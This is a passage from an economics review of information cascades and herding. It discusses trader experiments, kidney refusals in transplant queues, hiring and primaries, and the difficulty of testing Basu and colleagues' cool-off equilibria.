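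Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran the laboratory game with professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade, who make similar decisions for a living. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the professionals followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals. This is evidence that wrong herds also form among people other than students. It does not mean that the traders were irrational, because a Bayesian in a wrong cascade would do the same. The experiment also does not show that they herd when they trade, because purchases in a real market push up the price, which makes copying earlier buyers less attractive.

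Patients waiting for kidney transplants form a queue much like the one in herding models. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Zhang of patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them had refused. Once someone accepts a kidney, it is not offered again, so every later patient sees only refusals.

Suppose a kidney is equally likely to be good or bad, each patient's doctor judges it correctly 70% of the time, and patients accept it unless it is more likely to be bad. After two refusals, everyone else refuses, so patients waste 9% of good kidneys. Now suppose half of patients would refuse any kidney for personal reasons, such as being too ill for surgery that week, and nobody can see why others refused. Each refusal is weaker evidence, so it takes four in a row to make everyone else refuse. But refusals are also more common, and patients waste 18% of good kidneys.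 If doctors passed on the reasons for refusals, those made for personal reasons would no longer count against the kidney.

Later patients may also refuse because their doctors see the same faults in the donor's records. To isolate learning, a researcher has to compare kidneys that have equally good records but have been refused by different numbers of patients. Even then, doctors may notice faults that are missing from the researcher's data, and these would make both early and late refusals more likely.

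Bikhchandani and colleagues mention similar findings in hiring and politics. Field experiments have found that employers treat a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers have rejected the applicant. In the 2004 US Democratic presidential primaries, John Kerry's early victories over Howard Dean led later voters to support Kerry. Both findings have other possible explanations. Employers may think that skills fade during unemployment, and early victories also bring a candidate money and press coverage.

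Cascades are fragile, whereas pressure to conform tends to stabilise a practice, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, so a practice's response to news can also help distinguish the two. If a long-standing practice collapses after minor news, its followers were probably not just conforming, but if it survives strong contrary evidence, they probably had reasons to agree beyond what they had learned from one another.

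### Lasting coordination remains untested

None of these studies tests whether two firms can sustain joint investment while they keep receiving private evidence. In Agranov and colleagues' game, players keep receiving signals, but the payoff from a guess doesn't depend on what the others do. Participants learned from their own signals and became more accurate over time, which supports one part of Basu and colleagues' argument. The results don't show whether people who have become confident would also trust a partner to be confident. None of the laboratory games described here required participants to invest to obtain evidence, so the results don't show how many trials players run in a bandit game.

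The cool-off equilibria would be difficult to test directly. Experimenters often reproduce a discount factor by ending the game at random, so that δ = 0.9 means a 10% chance of stopping after each period. In the earlier example with that discount factor, the firms first try to invest in period 50, which fewer than 1% of games would reach. At δ = 0.99, 61% would reach period 50, but if a firm refused then, the next attempt would come at least 350 periods later, and only 3% of the remaining games would last that long.

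A further doubt is that the firms in Basu and colleagues' model never refuse to invest by accident, as real participants might. Suppose the project is good, both firms are certain of this, and each refuses by mistake 1% of the time. One or the other will then refuse about once every 50 periods of joint investment. If each refusal leads to a pause of at least 350 periods, they will invest in at most about one period in eight, and less often as the pauses lengthen.

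An error rate of 1% is optimistic. In Ivanov and colleagues' two-player games, students with a good signal and a low cost would have done best by investing immediately, whatever the other player knew, but more than a fifth of them waited. Two firms that each refused to invest that often would invest together for an average of only one or two periods before the next pause. People might well settle on a more forgiving rule, such as ignoring a single refusal after a long run of joint investment, but Basu and colleagues do not analyse such rules. An experiment could also show whether pairs start investing at all or settle on the equilibrium in which neither ever invests.
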